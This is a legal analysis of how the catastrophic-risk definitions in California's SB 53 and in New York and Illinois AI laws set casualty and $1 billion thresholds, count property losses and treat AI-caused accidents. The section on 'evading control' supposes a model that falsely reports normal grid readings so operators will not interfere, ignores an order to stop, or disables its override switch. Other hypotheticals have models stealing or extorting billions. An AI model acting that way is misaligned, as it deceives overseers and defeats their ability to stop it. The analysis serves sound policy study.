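Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as mainly a whistleblower bill. He expanded it in July, after the working group reported, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). He called the new text "a working draft" and asked for comments, so a phrase he later dropped was not necessarily a settled position.

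The July 8 definition and the RAISE Act both used the unusual phrase "rights in money or property" and the figures of 100 people and $1 billion. One bill may have borrowed from the other, or both from a common draft. The Assembly committee noted only that the two bills defined their risks similarly.

The conduct list changed and gained a name, "dangerous capability", defined as a model's capacity to do any of four things. One new item was evading the control of its developer or user, which SB 1047 could have covered only through its other items or the residual clause. The list also covered cyberattacks on any target, not just critical infrastructure, whether the model conducted the attack or assisted in it.

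On July 16 the committee published amendments that Wiener had agreed to, one of which lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. This widened the definition, because a plausible attack on 80 people could now count as catastrophic. The committee's analysis discusses the other main amendments under headings such as transparency, auditing and enforcement, often for several paragraphs, but doesn't mention this one. The new number appears only in the amended text, below a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

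No reason for the change from 100 people to 50 is on record. In the letters that the committee quotes, opponents asked for a narrower definition, not a lower number. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) quoted the figure of 100 in its letter without proposing another. When the figure was 100, the committee wrote that the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations", but it did not repeat this in September.

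The same amendments replaced "damage to rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property", and defined property as tangible or intangible. This may have narrowed coverage slightly, since a person can lose a right to be paid without losing property in the everyday sense, but including intangible property probably covers most such losses. The committee did not discuss this change either.

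### What opponents got by September

The July letters criticize the definition in the most detail, but they vary in quality. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the definition "vague and overreaching". However, the group attributed the phrase "materially likely" to the definition, which does not appear in the July 8 text, and objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the bill did not then include. The group may have been working from another draft, so its letter is weak evidence of problems in the July 8 text.

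CalChamber's coalition complained that a definition listing both a single incident and a "scheme, or course of conduct" was "contradictory" and vastly expanded the bill's scope. The definition was not contradictory, because the three terms are alternatives and a harm could meet any one of them. But the coalition was right about the scope, because a series of related attacks, each below the threshold, could have counted together as one scheme.

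It also objected that ordinary software can already "assist in a cyberattack", and cited the working group's marginal-risk test to argue that the law should cover only dangers specific to advanced AI. Wiener's September 5 amendments largely met these objections. The table compares the July 8 text with the enacted text, including the changes made on July 16.

| Change to SB 53 | Effect on coverage | Reason on record |
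|---|---|---|
| From more than 100 people to more than 50 | Wider | None |
| From "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to "single incident" | Narrower | None specific; CalChamber's coalition had asked for it |
| From conducting or assisting a cyberattack to an unsupervised cyberattack | Narrower | None specific; the coalition had objected to "assist" |
| From "limited human intervention" to no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Narrower | None specific; the coalition had objected to the phrase |
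| From "a serious or violent felony" to murder and assault | Mostly narrower: arson and kidnapping, for example, drop out | None |
| From all of a large developer's foundation models to frontier models only | Narrower | To address opposition concerns |
| New exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and loss of equity value | Narrower | To address opposition concerns |

The Assembly committee's September analysis explains the amendments in general terms. It states that the bill "has since been narrowed in several significant ways" to address opposition concerns, and lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes. The Assembly floor analysis, which members had for the final vote, repeats that entry. Neither analysis mentions the words "scheme, or course of conduct". It is reasonable to infer that the coalition's complaint led Wiener to remove them, since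 the deletion followed within two months, but the committee did not say so.

The committee defended the items that remained on the list by arguing that each one represents a capability that would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. That is plausible for designing a pathogen or writing malicious code, but much less so for assault or theft, which people commit without any expertise. The committee's other point, that these models can act with little or no human prompting, is a better argument for the crime item. Almost the same paragraph appears in the July analysis in support of the broader list, so it cannot explain why the list became shorter.

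The coalition had also asked for the bill to leave out several subjects. It won exclusions for publicly available information and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute, but only partly succeeded on cyberattacks. Blackmail and theft by deception remain on the list as extortion and theft by false pretense. In its September letter, the coalition still opposed the bill unless amended. The arguments that the committee quotes from the letter concern the size of developers, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, and the only complaint about the definition is that terms in the whistleblower section are subjective. This suggests that the amendments had dealt with most of the coalition's objections to the wording.

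Both California bills excluded public information, but the wording differs. SB 1047 excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". SB 53 dropped the reference to an ordinary person, which favours developers because a paper that only a specialist could find may now count as public. But SB 53 also requires the information to be publicly available in a substantially similar form, which makes the exclusion harder to use.

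The July 16 amendments attached duties to dangerous capabilities, with no minimum number of casualties. Developers would have had to publish their thresholds for those capabilities and report to the Attorney General the first time a model reached one. A model that became able to give expert help with a nerve agent could have triggered a report before anyone had estimated how many people an attack might hurt. In September, Wiener removed these duties and merged "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk, so the conduct list now matters only in combination with the scale threshold.

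He also cut back incident reporting. Under the July draft, any unauthorised access to model weights was reportable, even if nobody was hurt, and so was a loss of control that damaged property. The Future of Privacy Forum's mistake about property damage in loss-of-control incidents may come from one of these drafts.

### One attack under each version

Suppose a hacker follows a model's precise instructions to shut down part of California's power grid. The hacker could not have done it without the instructions, which are not available elsewhere. The attack kills 60 people and does $700 million of damage in a single night. Suppose too that the developer could have foreseen all this, and that each text applies to the model.

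| Version | Would the attack count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Yes | The damage exceeds $500 million |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Yes | The model gave precise instructions, and the damage exceeds $500 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No | The harm is too small on both measures, and a human directed the attack |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | No | The harm is too small on both measures |
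| SB 53 with the July 16 amendments | Yes | More than 50 people died, and the model assisted in a cyberattack |
| SB 53 as enacted | No | A human directed the attack |

If the attack had killed 6,000 people instead of 60, both July versions of SB 53 would have covered it. The enacted law still would not, because the September amendments removed human-directed cyberattacks from the list of covered conduct.

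### New York and Illinois adopt California's words

The bill that replaced the core of the RAISE Act in March 2026 substituted California's definition for New York's, with mixed effects.

Coverage widened in four ways. The casualty threshold fell from 100 or more to more than 50. Evasion of control was added to the list, and a cyberattack no longer had to be a crime under the penal law. The three-part test for harm inflicted by another person was also dropped, leaving the test of whether the developer's activities would materially contribute to the harm.

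However, New York narrowed its crime clause from nearly every serious offence in the penal law to murder, assault, extortion and theft. The weapons item now requires expert-level assistance, whereas the original covered any weapon whose creation or use the developer's model had materially enabled. New York also adopted the single-incident rule and California's exclusions. On balance, the new definition is narrower because the lower threshold applies to a much shorter list of conduct.

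The consequences of meeting the definition also changed. The original act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The replacement mainly requires disclosure, and its penalties are much lower.

New York most likely changed the wording to match California's, which would spare companies from assessing the same model against two definitions. There is no known separate explanation from New York for the individual changes. If so, the state also adopted compromises that Wiener had made with California's business groups, whether or not New York's own legislators agreed with each one.

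The definition refers to crimes without defining them, so the same words may mean slightly different things in each state. In California a person can commit assault by attempting to injure someone, while in New York the offence generally requires an actual injury. New York's penal law also uses "larceny" for most of what California calls theft. These differences should seldom matter at this scale, because an attack that seriously injures more than 50 people would probably count as assault in either state.

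Illinois's SB 315 did not change the definition's scope. The official text does not add fraud to the listed crimes, although Davis Wright Tremaine's summary includes it. The omission could matter if a model, without supervision, spread false reports about a commodity and caused traders to lose $2 billion. That might well be fraud, but it would be theft by false pretense only if the lie induced the victims to hand over their property. Traders who sold to one another at distorted prices would not clearly fit that description.

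## How are deaths, injuries and dollars counted, and why these amounts?

The laws set separate thresholds for people and property, and a harm must exceed at least one of them. Deaths and serious injuries count equally toward the first threshold and do not count toward the second. An event that kills 40 people and does $900 million of property damage therefore meets neither. What counts as property damage is less clear, especially after a cyberattack, when much of the cost may be lost business. Neither California's legislative findings nor the Assembly committee's analysis of the final bill explains why the thresholds are 50 people and $1 billion.

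### Counting people

The acts refer to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Because the phrase has only one number, and it is a number of people, the natural reading is that each victim counts once, whether dead or seriously injured. On that reading, 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. A developer could argue that the laws set separate thresholds of more than 50 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries.

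A serious injury counts as much as a death, so the total stays the same if an injured victim later dies. Timing could matter for people who seem unhurt at first, such as those who develop cancer years after a radiological attack. The acts set no deadline for the death or injury, so these victims could count if the attack caused their illness.

The definition has no geographic limit, so deaths abroad count the same as deaths in California, New York or Illinois. Minor injuries don't count, however many there are, so an attack that only gave 10,000 people a mild cough would cause no casualties under the definition.

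### How many deaths equal $1 billion?

Government economists use the "value of a statistical life" to compare deaths with money when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025. This figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of a particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

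At that value, the two thresholds compare as follows:

- 51 deaths × $14.2 million = about $724 million
- $1 billion ÷ $14.2 million = about 70.4 deaths

The casualty threshold is easier to reach because the smallest number of deaths that exceeds it is worth 72 percent of the property threshold. It would take 71 deaths to exceed $1 billion. Other federal agencies set their own values, so these results depend partly on which agency's value is used.

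Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per person, about 41 percent above the department's value. By this measure, the laws weigh human casualties more heavily against property than the department does. This is easy to defend for deaths, because many people would consider a mass killing worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents.

The casualty threshold is harder to defend for injuries. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also has a method for valuing injury prevention, whereas the state laws count every serious injury the same as a death. If a typical serious injury were worth a tenth of a death, 51 serious injuries would be worth only $72 million.

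The table uses these values to compare five events. It assumes that each event meets every other part of the definition.

| Event | Exceeds a threshold? | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| 51 serious injuries, no property damage | Yes, for people | $72 million, if an injury is worth a tenth of a death |
| 51 deaths, no property damage | Yes, for people | $724 million |
| No casualties, $1.01 billion of damage | Yes, for property | $1.01 billion |
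| 40 deaths, $900 million of damage | No | $1.47 billion |
| 50 deaths, exactly $1 billion of damage | No | $1.71 billion |

The two events that fall outside the laws have the highest combined values. Legislators could have avoided this by adding the two kinds of harm together. For example, a law could divide the number of casualties by 50, divide the damage by $1 billion, and cover any event where the results add up to more than 1. The event with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage would score 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and be covered.

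Such a formula would openly equate one casualty with $20 million of property damage, which legislators may not want to put in a statute. It would also make developers estimate both kinds of harm for every scenario. With separate thresholds, a developer that has already found a foreseeable and material risk of 51 deaths doesn't need to estimate the property damage.

The gap probably matters less for forecasts than for past events. An attack expected to kill about 40 people will often have a foreseeable and material chance of killing more than 50, and that chance is enough to meet the legal definition.

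### Which losses count as property damage?

All three acts count "damage to, or loss of, property" and define property as "tangible or intangible property". This definition includes non-physical property but doesn't otherwise specify what counts as property. Buildings, machines and cash clearly count, and bank balances, patents and cryptocurrency probably do too.

If a model acting without supervision extorts $1.1 billion from a bank, the bank has clearly lost property. It shouldn't matter that someone else now has the money, because the acts refer to loss of property, not a net loss for society. If the bank reverses the payments the next day, it is less clear that there has been a loss.

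It is harder to say whether lost business income counts as lost property. Suppose a cyberattack closes a carmaker's plants for a month, and the company loses $1.2 billion of income but no equipment. The argument against counting this loss is that the company never owned its future sales, so it lost expected income rather than property. Legislators could also have written "economic loss" if they wanted to cover such losses.

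Two arguments favor counting lost income. A contractual right to payment is a form of intangible property, so orders that customers had signed and then cancelled might count. Courts also often compensate owners for losing the use of damaged property during repairs. The better reading is probably that lost income counts, if at all, when it results from damage to something the company owned. For the carmaker, the answer would then depend on whether the attack damaged its computers or only made them temporarily unavailable.

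A court would have little reason to adopt the broader, outdated description of the property test that appears in one legislative document. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the test as "damage to rights in money or property", which could more easily cover an unpaid invoice. Wiener had already agreed in July to replace that phrase, and the document gives the enacted wording elsewhere. Staff had probably carried the passage over from an earlier analysis, since it also refers to "a foundation model" where the final bill has "a frontier model".

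The cost of repairs after an attack should count as damage, since repair cost is a common measure of it. That reasoning doesn't apply to money a company later spends on better security, which repairs nothing. The cost of checking systems that turn out to be undamaged is a less clear case.

Corrupted data probably count as damaged property because the acts include intangible property. If the owner has a backup, the damage may be no more than the cost of restoring the data. Without a backup, the owner might claim the cost of re-creating the data or, if that is impossible, their value.

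The acts do not provide a method for valuing damage, even to physical property. Suppose an attack destroys 500 old electrical transformers that would each have sold for $1 million but cost $3 million to replace. The loss is $500 million by sale price and $1.5 billion by replacement cost, and only the second figure exceeds the threshold. Replacement cost seems more sensible for equipment that a utility has to replace, but the acts don't require it.

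These uncertainties can add up. Suppose a frontier model, acting without supervision, attacks a logistics company in what is plainly a single incident. The company then has the following losses:

| Loss | Amount | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruined computers | $300 million | Yes |
| Cost of re-creating corrupted records | $250 million | Probably |
| Income lost while systems are down | $600 million | Uncertain |
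| New security equipment | $100 million | Probably not |
| Fall in the company's market value | $4 billion | No |

The computers and records come to $550 million, well short of the threshold. Including lost income would raise the total to $1.15 billion, enough for a foreseeable and material risk of this attack to count as catastrophic. The laws don't specify whether to include lost income, so a developer deciding whether to assess attacks of this kind would have to judge that for itself.

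### Why falls in share prices do not count

Each act excludes "loss of value of equity." Without this exclusion, a fall in share prices might have counted as damage, because shares are intangible property. The exclusion appears twice in AGORA's copy of SB 53, once for the main duties and once for the whistleblower section. The Illinois General Assembly put its version in the civil penalties section, but it applies to the whole act. None of the acts defines equity, which most naturally means an ownership stake in a company, whether or not the shares trade on an exchange.

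Excluding lost share value is sensible for two reasons, although the committee gave neither. A company worth $1 trillion loses $1 billion of market value when its shares fall by 0.1 percent, so embarrassing news about a model could cause a loss above the threshold. Including share prices could also count the same loss twice. When a refinery burns down, its owner's shares may fall partly because investors know the refinery is gone.

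The Assembly committee described the exclusion too broadly, as an exemption for "risks that would result in loss of the value of equity". The exclusion removes share losses from the damage total but does not exempt the risk that caused them. If a model helped with a chemical attack that killed 60 people and made share prices collapse, the deaths alone would exceed the casualty threshold.

It also matters whether the owner loses the shares or only some of their value. If a model acting without supervision broke into brokerage accounts and transferred $2 billion of shares to a criminal, the owners would lose the shares themselves, which is a loss of property even if the share price never changed.

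It is less certain whether a fall in bond prices counts. A bond is a loan to a company or government, not an ownership stake, so the exclusion for equity does not apply. But the fall counts only if a loss of market value is "damage to, or loss of, property". One could argue that it must be, because legislators would otherwise not have needed to exclude equity. However, the committee also wrote that the amendment "clarifies" the treatment of equity, so it may only have removed a doubt. The text does not settle this, and a large fall in government bonds could involve far more than $1 billion.

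### Would a crash like that of May 2010 count?

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of their losses the same afternoon. Computerised trading played a large part. Suppose a frontier model with authority to trade caused a similar crash today.

The fall in companies' market value would be far more than $1 billion, but none of it would count. This would be true even if prices never recovered, because the exclusion applies however long a loss lasts. An investor who panicked and sold at the lowest price would have a permanent loss, but it would still be a loss of value of equity, and the acts have no exception for investors who have sold.

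Losses on futures contracts, which let investors bet on a share index without owning shares, are more debatable. A futures contract is not an ownership stake, so the exclusion may not apply to it. The investor would still have to show that losing money on a trade is a loss of property. One side's loss on such a contract is also the other side's gain, and the acts contain no rule on whether to subtract the gains.

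Even if futures losses did count, the crash would usually not meet the conduct requirement, because a badly judged sale is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes. The model would have to do something else on the list, such as evade its user's control by continuing to trade after the user had tried to stop it. A crash like the one in 2010 would therefore almost certainly fall outside the definition.

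The answer could change if the model stole money as well as moving prices. Suppose that, without supervision, it broke into brokerage accounts, sold the customers' shares and sent $2 billion of the proceeds to an outside account. The customers would have lost $2 billion of property through a cyberattack and a theft, which would exceed the threshold even without counting losses from the fall in the market.

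### How the amounts compare with other US thresholds

Congress created a programme after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to share the cost of terrorism insurance between private insurers and the federal government. US Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2002), which includes amendments through 2019, has several thresholds, each with its own purpose:

| Amount | What it measures | What happens above it |
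|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Property and casualty insurance losses from an act | The Treasury Secretary may certify the act as terrorism, if it meets the other conditions |
| $200 million | The insurance industry's losses from certified acts in a calendar year | The federal government can start to share the cost |
| $100 billion | Total insured losses in a calendar year | The government pays nothing toward the excess, and neither do insurers that have met their deductibles |

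Congress's $5 million threshold works somewhat like the $1 billion threshold in the AI laws, because both are combined with conditions on what happened. To count as an act of terrorism, an act must not only cause a large enough loss but also be violent or dangerous, cause damage of a specified kind, and be part of an effort to coerce the public or influence the government.

The $1 billion threshold is 200 times the $5 million that permits certification and five times the $200 million that allows federal payments. The AI laws also require the damage to come from a single incident, while the $200 million threshold counts total losses from all certified acts in a year. Three certified attacks with $80 million of insured losses each would together exceed it.

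This comparison does not show that $1 billion is too high. The terrorism programme determines who pays after an attack, and its low threshold for certification does little harm because a much higher one controls payment. The AI laws set which dangers a company must study in advance, and a $5 million threshold would cover many ordinary crimes. An amount between $5 million and $1 billion, such as $200 million, would be harder to dismiss, since the laws mainly require companies to assess and disclose risks, not pay for them.

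The terrorism act and the AI laws also measure losses differently. The terrorism act counts losses covered by certain commercial insurance policies, which can include lost business income if a policy insures it. The AI laws count property losses whether or not the property is insured, but do not specify whether lost income counts as property. Under the terrorism programme, an official decides whether an event qualifies, and no court may review that decision. The AI laws do not assign an official to certify that a risk is catastrophic.

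Federal nuclear law has a comparable category, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which exists to help victims get compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find both a substantial release of radioactive material or radiation beyond the site and substantial harm to people or property there. After such a finding, those responsible give up certain legal defences. As in the AI laws, the amount of harm is only part of the test. However, this rule also applies after an accident, when investigators can examine what happened. Neither federal scheme provides a ready-made figure for a law about assessing future risks.

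### Is there a reason for 50 and $1 billion?

In its September analysis, the Assembly committee discusses at length why frontier models might be dangerous, but does not explain why the law should start at 50 casualties or $1 billion. The working group's advice on marginal risk helps explain the choice of dangers, but not the number of victims. In a letter of support, the AI company Anthropic refers to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages" without defending either threshold.

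Since New York and Illinois adopted California's wording, their agreement on the amounts is not independent evidence that the amounts are right.

The earlier thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion work out to $10 million per person, close to the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life for 2017, $10.2 million. Someone may have chosen the two amounts to be roughly equal, but they are also obvious round numbers, and there is no known record of such a calculation. The later change to 50 people removed the match. At the department's 2025 value, $1 billion would correspond to about 70 people.

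Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because no fact about AI makes 51 deaths catastrophic and 50 not. The exact number matters little for the worst dangers the committee described. A pathogen capable of causing a pandemic would exceed either 50 or 100 casualties if it spread. The number matters more for limited chemical attacks, thefts and cyberattacks, whose likely harm may be close to a threshold. It would have helped if legislators had explained what they wanted companies to assess, particularly in these cases.

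### What inflation will do to the thresholds

None of the three acts adjusts the $1 billion for inflation. As prices rise, the same physical damage will cost more, which will make the property threshold easier to reach but will not affect the casualty threshold. If inflation averaged 3 percent a year, damage that costs $744 million today would cost $1 billion in ten years.

The US Department of Transportation, by contrast, updates its value of a statistical life for changes in both prices and real incomes. The value rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, or about 3.5 percent a year. At those values, $1 billion was equal to about 110 deaths in 2012 and about 70 in 2025. If the value keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach $20 million around 2035, when $1 billion will equal 50 deaths. After that, the property threshold will be the lower of the two by this measure.

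The working group had advised policymakers to create ways to update the numerical thresholds that determine which models and developers a law covers. California followed this advice by requiring its Department of Technology to review those definitions every year, but the required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the agencies may use their annual reports to recommend changes to any part of the act, including the $1 billion damage threshold. In all three states, the amount will stay the same until legislators change it.

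## Would a major infrastructure accident caused by AI count?

A major infrastructure accident caused by AI usually would not count. It could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property and still fall outside all three laws, because a mistaken command is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes. It would count if the model had evaded control, but it is debatable whether a malfunction amounts to evading control.

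The North American blackout of August 2003 and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 are good test cases. Neither accident involved a frontier model or an attacker, so testing the thresholds requires supposing that a frontier model had made the mistakes.

### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout began shortly after 4 p.m. on August 14 and hit an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some parts of the United States had no power for four days.

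The trouble started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electric company. The Register (2004) reported that its alarm software failed that afternoon without alerting the control room. According to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, staff did not know their monitoring software had stopped working, and trees the company had failed to trim short-circuited three of its high-capacity lines. Another major line shut down just before 4:06 p.m. In the Task Force's timeline, the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid less than five minutes later.

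Investigators of the 2003 blackout looked for a cyberattack and found none. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability body, NERC, attributes the blackout to "decisions, actions, and the failure to act" of people and organisations, rather than to the failed alarm or the trees themselves.

Now suppose a utility uses a frontier model to monitor the grid and switch lines, and nobody checks its commands. The model's alarm feed freezes, so it treats the grid as healthy and sends a command that starts a blackout of the same size. Suppose also that the developer sold the model for this kind of work, so the risk was foreseeable and material.

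Whether the blackout would pass the casualty threshold depends on how one counts the deaths. Untapped Cities' *2003 Blackout* (2020) gives six blackout-related deaths in New York City. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) used the city's records from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died on those days without the blackout, allowing for weather and season, and found that about 90 more had died. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 287 percent) and other deaths by 25 percent (12 to 41 percent). The study also found that the blackout had not merely brought forward deaths that were a few days away.

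Most of these deaths did not look like blackout accidents. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites some possible explanations, including the strain of climbing stairs when elevators stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

The laws don't require anyone to identify the victims. A developer assessing a risk in advance has only estimates, so a forecast of 90 excess deaths should be enough to meet the casualty threshold. Proving afterwards that more than 50 people had died would be harder. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days. Their interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula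 blackout* estimates about 160 more deaths than the seven that Spain officially confirmed, and a developer that wanted to avoid the threshold would cite the official figure.

The property threshold is just as uncertain, even though the Task Force gives total US costs of $4 billion to $10 billion. ELCON's *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), from an association of electricity consumers, includes a breakdown by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group:

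| Type of cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Income lost by workers and investors | $4.2 billion |
| Costs to utilities | $1 billion to $2 billion |
| Lost or spoiled goods | $380 million to $940 million |
| Extra costs to government agencies | $15 million to $100 million |

Only the spoiled goods are clearly a loss of property, and even the high estimate of their value is below $1 billion. But consumer prices have risen by roughly three-quarters since 2003, so the same goods would cost about $670 million to $1.6 billion today. If lost income counts, which is unclear from the laws, the blackout's losses would easily exceed $1 billion. ELCON also cites an estimate by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association that manufacturers in that state alone had $1.08 billion in direct costs from the blackout.

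### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed, and many could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses.

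Much of that was the cost of businesses being unable to operate, so the same doubt about lost income applies. But a computer that cannot start is more plausibly "damaged" than one that has lost power, and someone had to repair many of these by hand. $1 billion spread over 8.5 million computers is about $118 each. Many repairs probably cost less than that, although a company that also lost data would have had a larger claim.

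Suppose a frontier model wrote the file and released it to every customer without human review. Assume from here on that both accidents pass a scale threshold.

### Why a mistake does not fit the conduct list

The weapons item plainly doesn't apply. The second item covers unsupervised cyberattacks and four crimes. The model was certainly unsupervised in both accidents, so whether this item applies depends on whether the model's actions amounted to a cyberattack or one of those crimes.

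The CrowdStrike update was probably not a cyberattack, although it disabled more computers than most real attacks do. An attack normally involves a hostile purpose, and the customers had installed the software and allowed it to update itself. The word "cyberattack" also appears next to four crimes that usually involve deliberate wrongdoing, and courts often interpret a word in light of the words around it. California's findings refer to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", according to AGORA's copy, which supports this reading. Even if a cyberattack need not be a crime, an update that its author expected to work is hard to classify as a cyberattack.

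The four crimes depend on the offender's state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. The rules differ between states, but in outline they are:

| Crime | Mental element |
|---|---|
| Murder | Usually an intent to kill, or a knowing or extreme disregard for human life |
| Assault | California: a deliberate act, knowing the facts that make it likely to result in force against someone. New York: usually intent or recklessness. Illinois: knowingly making someone fear a physical attack |
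| Extortion | Intent to obtain something through threats or force |
| Theft | Intent to deprive the owner of property |

Felony murder, a killing during certain other serious crimes, is an exception to the first row, but it does not apply to an accident in which nobody was committing a crime.

The test is whether the model's conduct would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human", so nobody has to prove that the model has intentions. It is harder to decide what this hypothetical human knew. The most sensible approach is to assume the human had the same information as the model, since the same switching command can be murder or an innocent mistake depending on what the person expects to happen. An operator who blacked out a city because the alarms had failed would not be guilty of murder, so the 2003 accident would not meet the test.

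The result could be different if the model's records showed that it had predicted the deaths. For example, it might have cut power to a district to save the utility a small sum after predicting that patients on home ventilators there would die. A human who did this might well be guilty of murder, so the blackout could count even though killing was not the aim.

An accident might also count in New York as assault, which the state defines to include recklessly injuring someone and even some negligent injuries with a weapon or other dangerous instrument. A fatal injury is still an injury, so a lawyer could argue that a model that recklessly killed 60 people had committed assault 60 times. A court might well reject this argument, because manslaughter is not on the list of crimes in New York's definition, and legislators who wanted to cover reckless killing could have included it.

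Illinois has the opposite problem, because assault there means putting someone in fear of being attacked, and injuring them is a separate crime called battery. Read literally, the text on the Illinois General Assembly's website would cover the threat but not the injury. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and a court would probably give "assault" its everyday meaning.

Several crimes that are not on the list would fit infrastructure disasters better:

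- Manslaughter includes killing someone recklessly, and in California it can also include killing through criminal negligence. New York treats criminally negligent homicide as a separate crime.
- Arson covers deliberately set fires.
- Vandalism, which New York calls criminal mischief, covers deliberate damage to property.

Because arson and vandalism are absent, even damage that a model causes on purpose may not count. Suppose a refinery gives a frontier model full authority over its equipment, and the model deliberately overheats a unit until it burns down, causing a $2 billion loss. This isn't theft, because the model has taken nothing. It may not be a cyberattack either, since the model had permission to use every computer involved. If nobody was hurt, whether the incident counts would depend on whether the model had evaded control.

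### Is a runaway malfunction "evading control"?

Only the third item on the list, evading the control of the developer or user, could plausibly cover an ordinary accident. Read narrowly, it applies only when the model gets around some form of human control, but a wider reading would include a malfunction that nobody can stop.

The wording favours the narrow reading. People evade a tax or a pursuer by doing something to avoid it, and the definition requires an incident that involves a model "doing" one of the listed things. If the connection between a model and its operators breaks, the model is out of their control but has not evaded their control. The acts also use a different phrase, "loss of control", for one kind of reportable incident, and courts usually assume that legislators use different words to mean different things.

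The structure of the list also suggests that a lack of full control isn't enough to bring an accident under the third item. Nobody is fully in control during most serious accidents, so if that were enough, the third item would cover most disasters caused by a model. It would then have made little sense to limit the second item so carefully to cyberattacks and four crimes.

The best argument for the wide reading comes from California's findings. Their three examples of risks from misuse and malfunctions are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The first two are malicious uses, so loss of control seems to be the example of a malfunction. Evading control is the only item on the conduct list that resembles it. If that item left out malfunctions, the legislature would have named a danger in its findings but largely omitted it from the definition. California also tells courts to interpret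 its act liberally.

This argument is weaker in New York. The findings in the New York State Senate's bill closely follow California's, but the corresponding sentence ends at "catastrophic risks" and doesn't mention malfunctions or loss of control. A New York court would therefore have less reason to read the operative words broadly, even though they are the same in both states.

Supporters of the wide reading can also point out that the item does not mention intent or deception. When the drafters wanted to require deception, they wrote "deceptive techniques", as they did for another kind of reportable incident. But this omission only shows that the model need not trick anyone. It could evade control openly, for example by locking out its operators.

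Both sides can cite the list of topics for a developer's framework, which includes risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The phrase suggests that the drafters were thinking of models that work around human control. But it appears only as an example of the risks from internal use, so it doesn't prove that other losses of control are excluded.

The table applies the two readings to variations on the blackout.

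| What the model does | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| It sends one wrong command, and the grid collapses before anyone can react | No | Doubtful: nobody can stop the blackout, but the model itself is not out of control |
| It keeps sending wrong commands because a fault blocks the operators' order to stop | No | Yes |
| It receives the order but carries on, having wrongly calculated that stopping would cause a blackout | Probably | Yes |
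| It reports normal readings so that the operators will not interfere | Probably | Yes |
| It disables the operators' override switch | Yes | Yes |

The narrow reading seems better, as long as it doesn't require a plan to escape. In the second row, the model does nothing to resist the order, so calling this "evasion" stretches the word's ordinary meaning. In the third row, the model makes an honest mistake about the grid, but it still defeats an attempt to control the model. A court that gave more weight to the findings could reasonably disagree with the narrow reading.

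The CrowdStrike case is easier. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed stayed broken. If a model had written and released the file, its operators could still have stopped it from sending more. They could not have undone the damage, but that is different from the model evading their control.

The choice of reading mostly affects what a developer must do before an accident. If the runaway model in the second row killed even one person, the developer would have to report a loss of control under either reading, but only the wide reading would have required a large developer to address the danger beforehand. In the first row, the developer probably would not have to report the blackout even afterwards, because the model was following its operators' instructions and made a mistake. European Union incident rules, by contrast, expressly include serious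 disruption of critical infrastructure.

### The same accidents under the earlier bills

The original RAISE Act's wider crime clause included offences of recklessness and gross negligence, such as manslaughter, but it did not cover every accident. In New York, a person is reckless only if they are aware of and consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gross negligence is harder to define because New York's general rules on criminal intent instead use the term "criminal negligence", which means failing to notice such a risk when the failure is a gross departure from ordinary care.

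A model whose alarms had silently failed would probably not meet either standard. It would be different if the model had received clear warnings. The Task Force's timeline for 2003 lists "many phone calls" during the period when FirstEnergy was losing its lines. If callers had similarly told the model that its information about the grid was wrong, and it had carried on anyway, a human in its place might have been guilty of reckless homicide or reckless damage to property.

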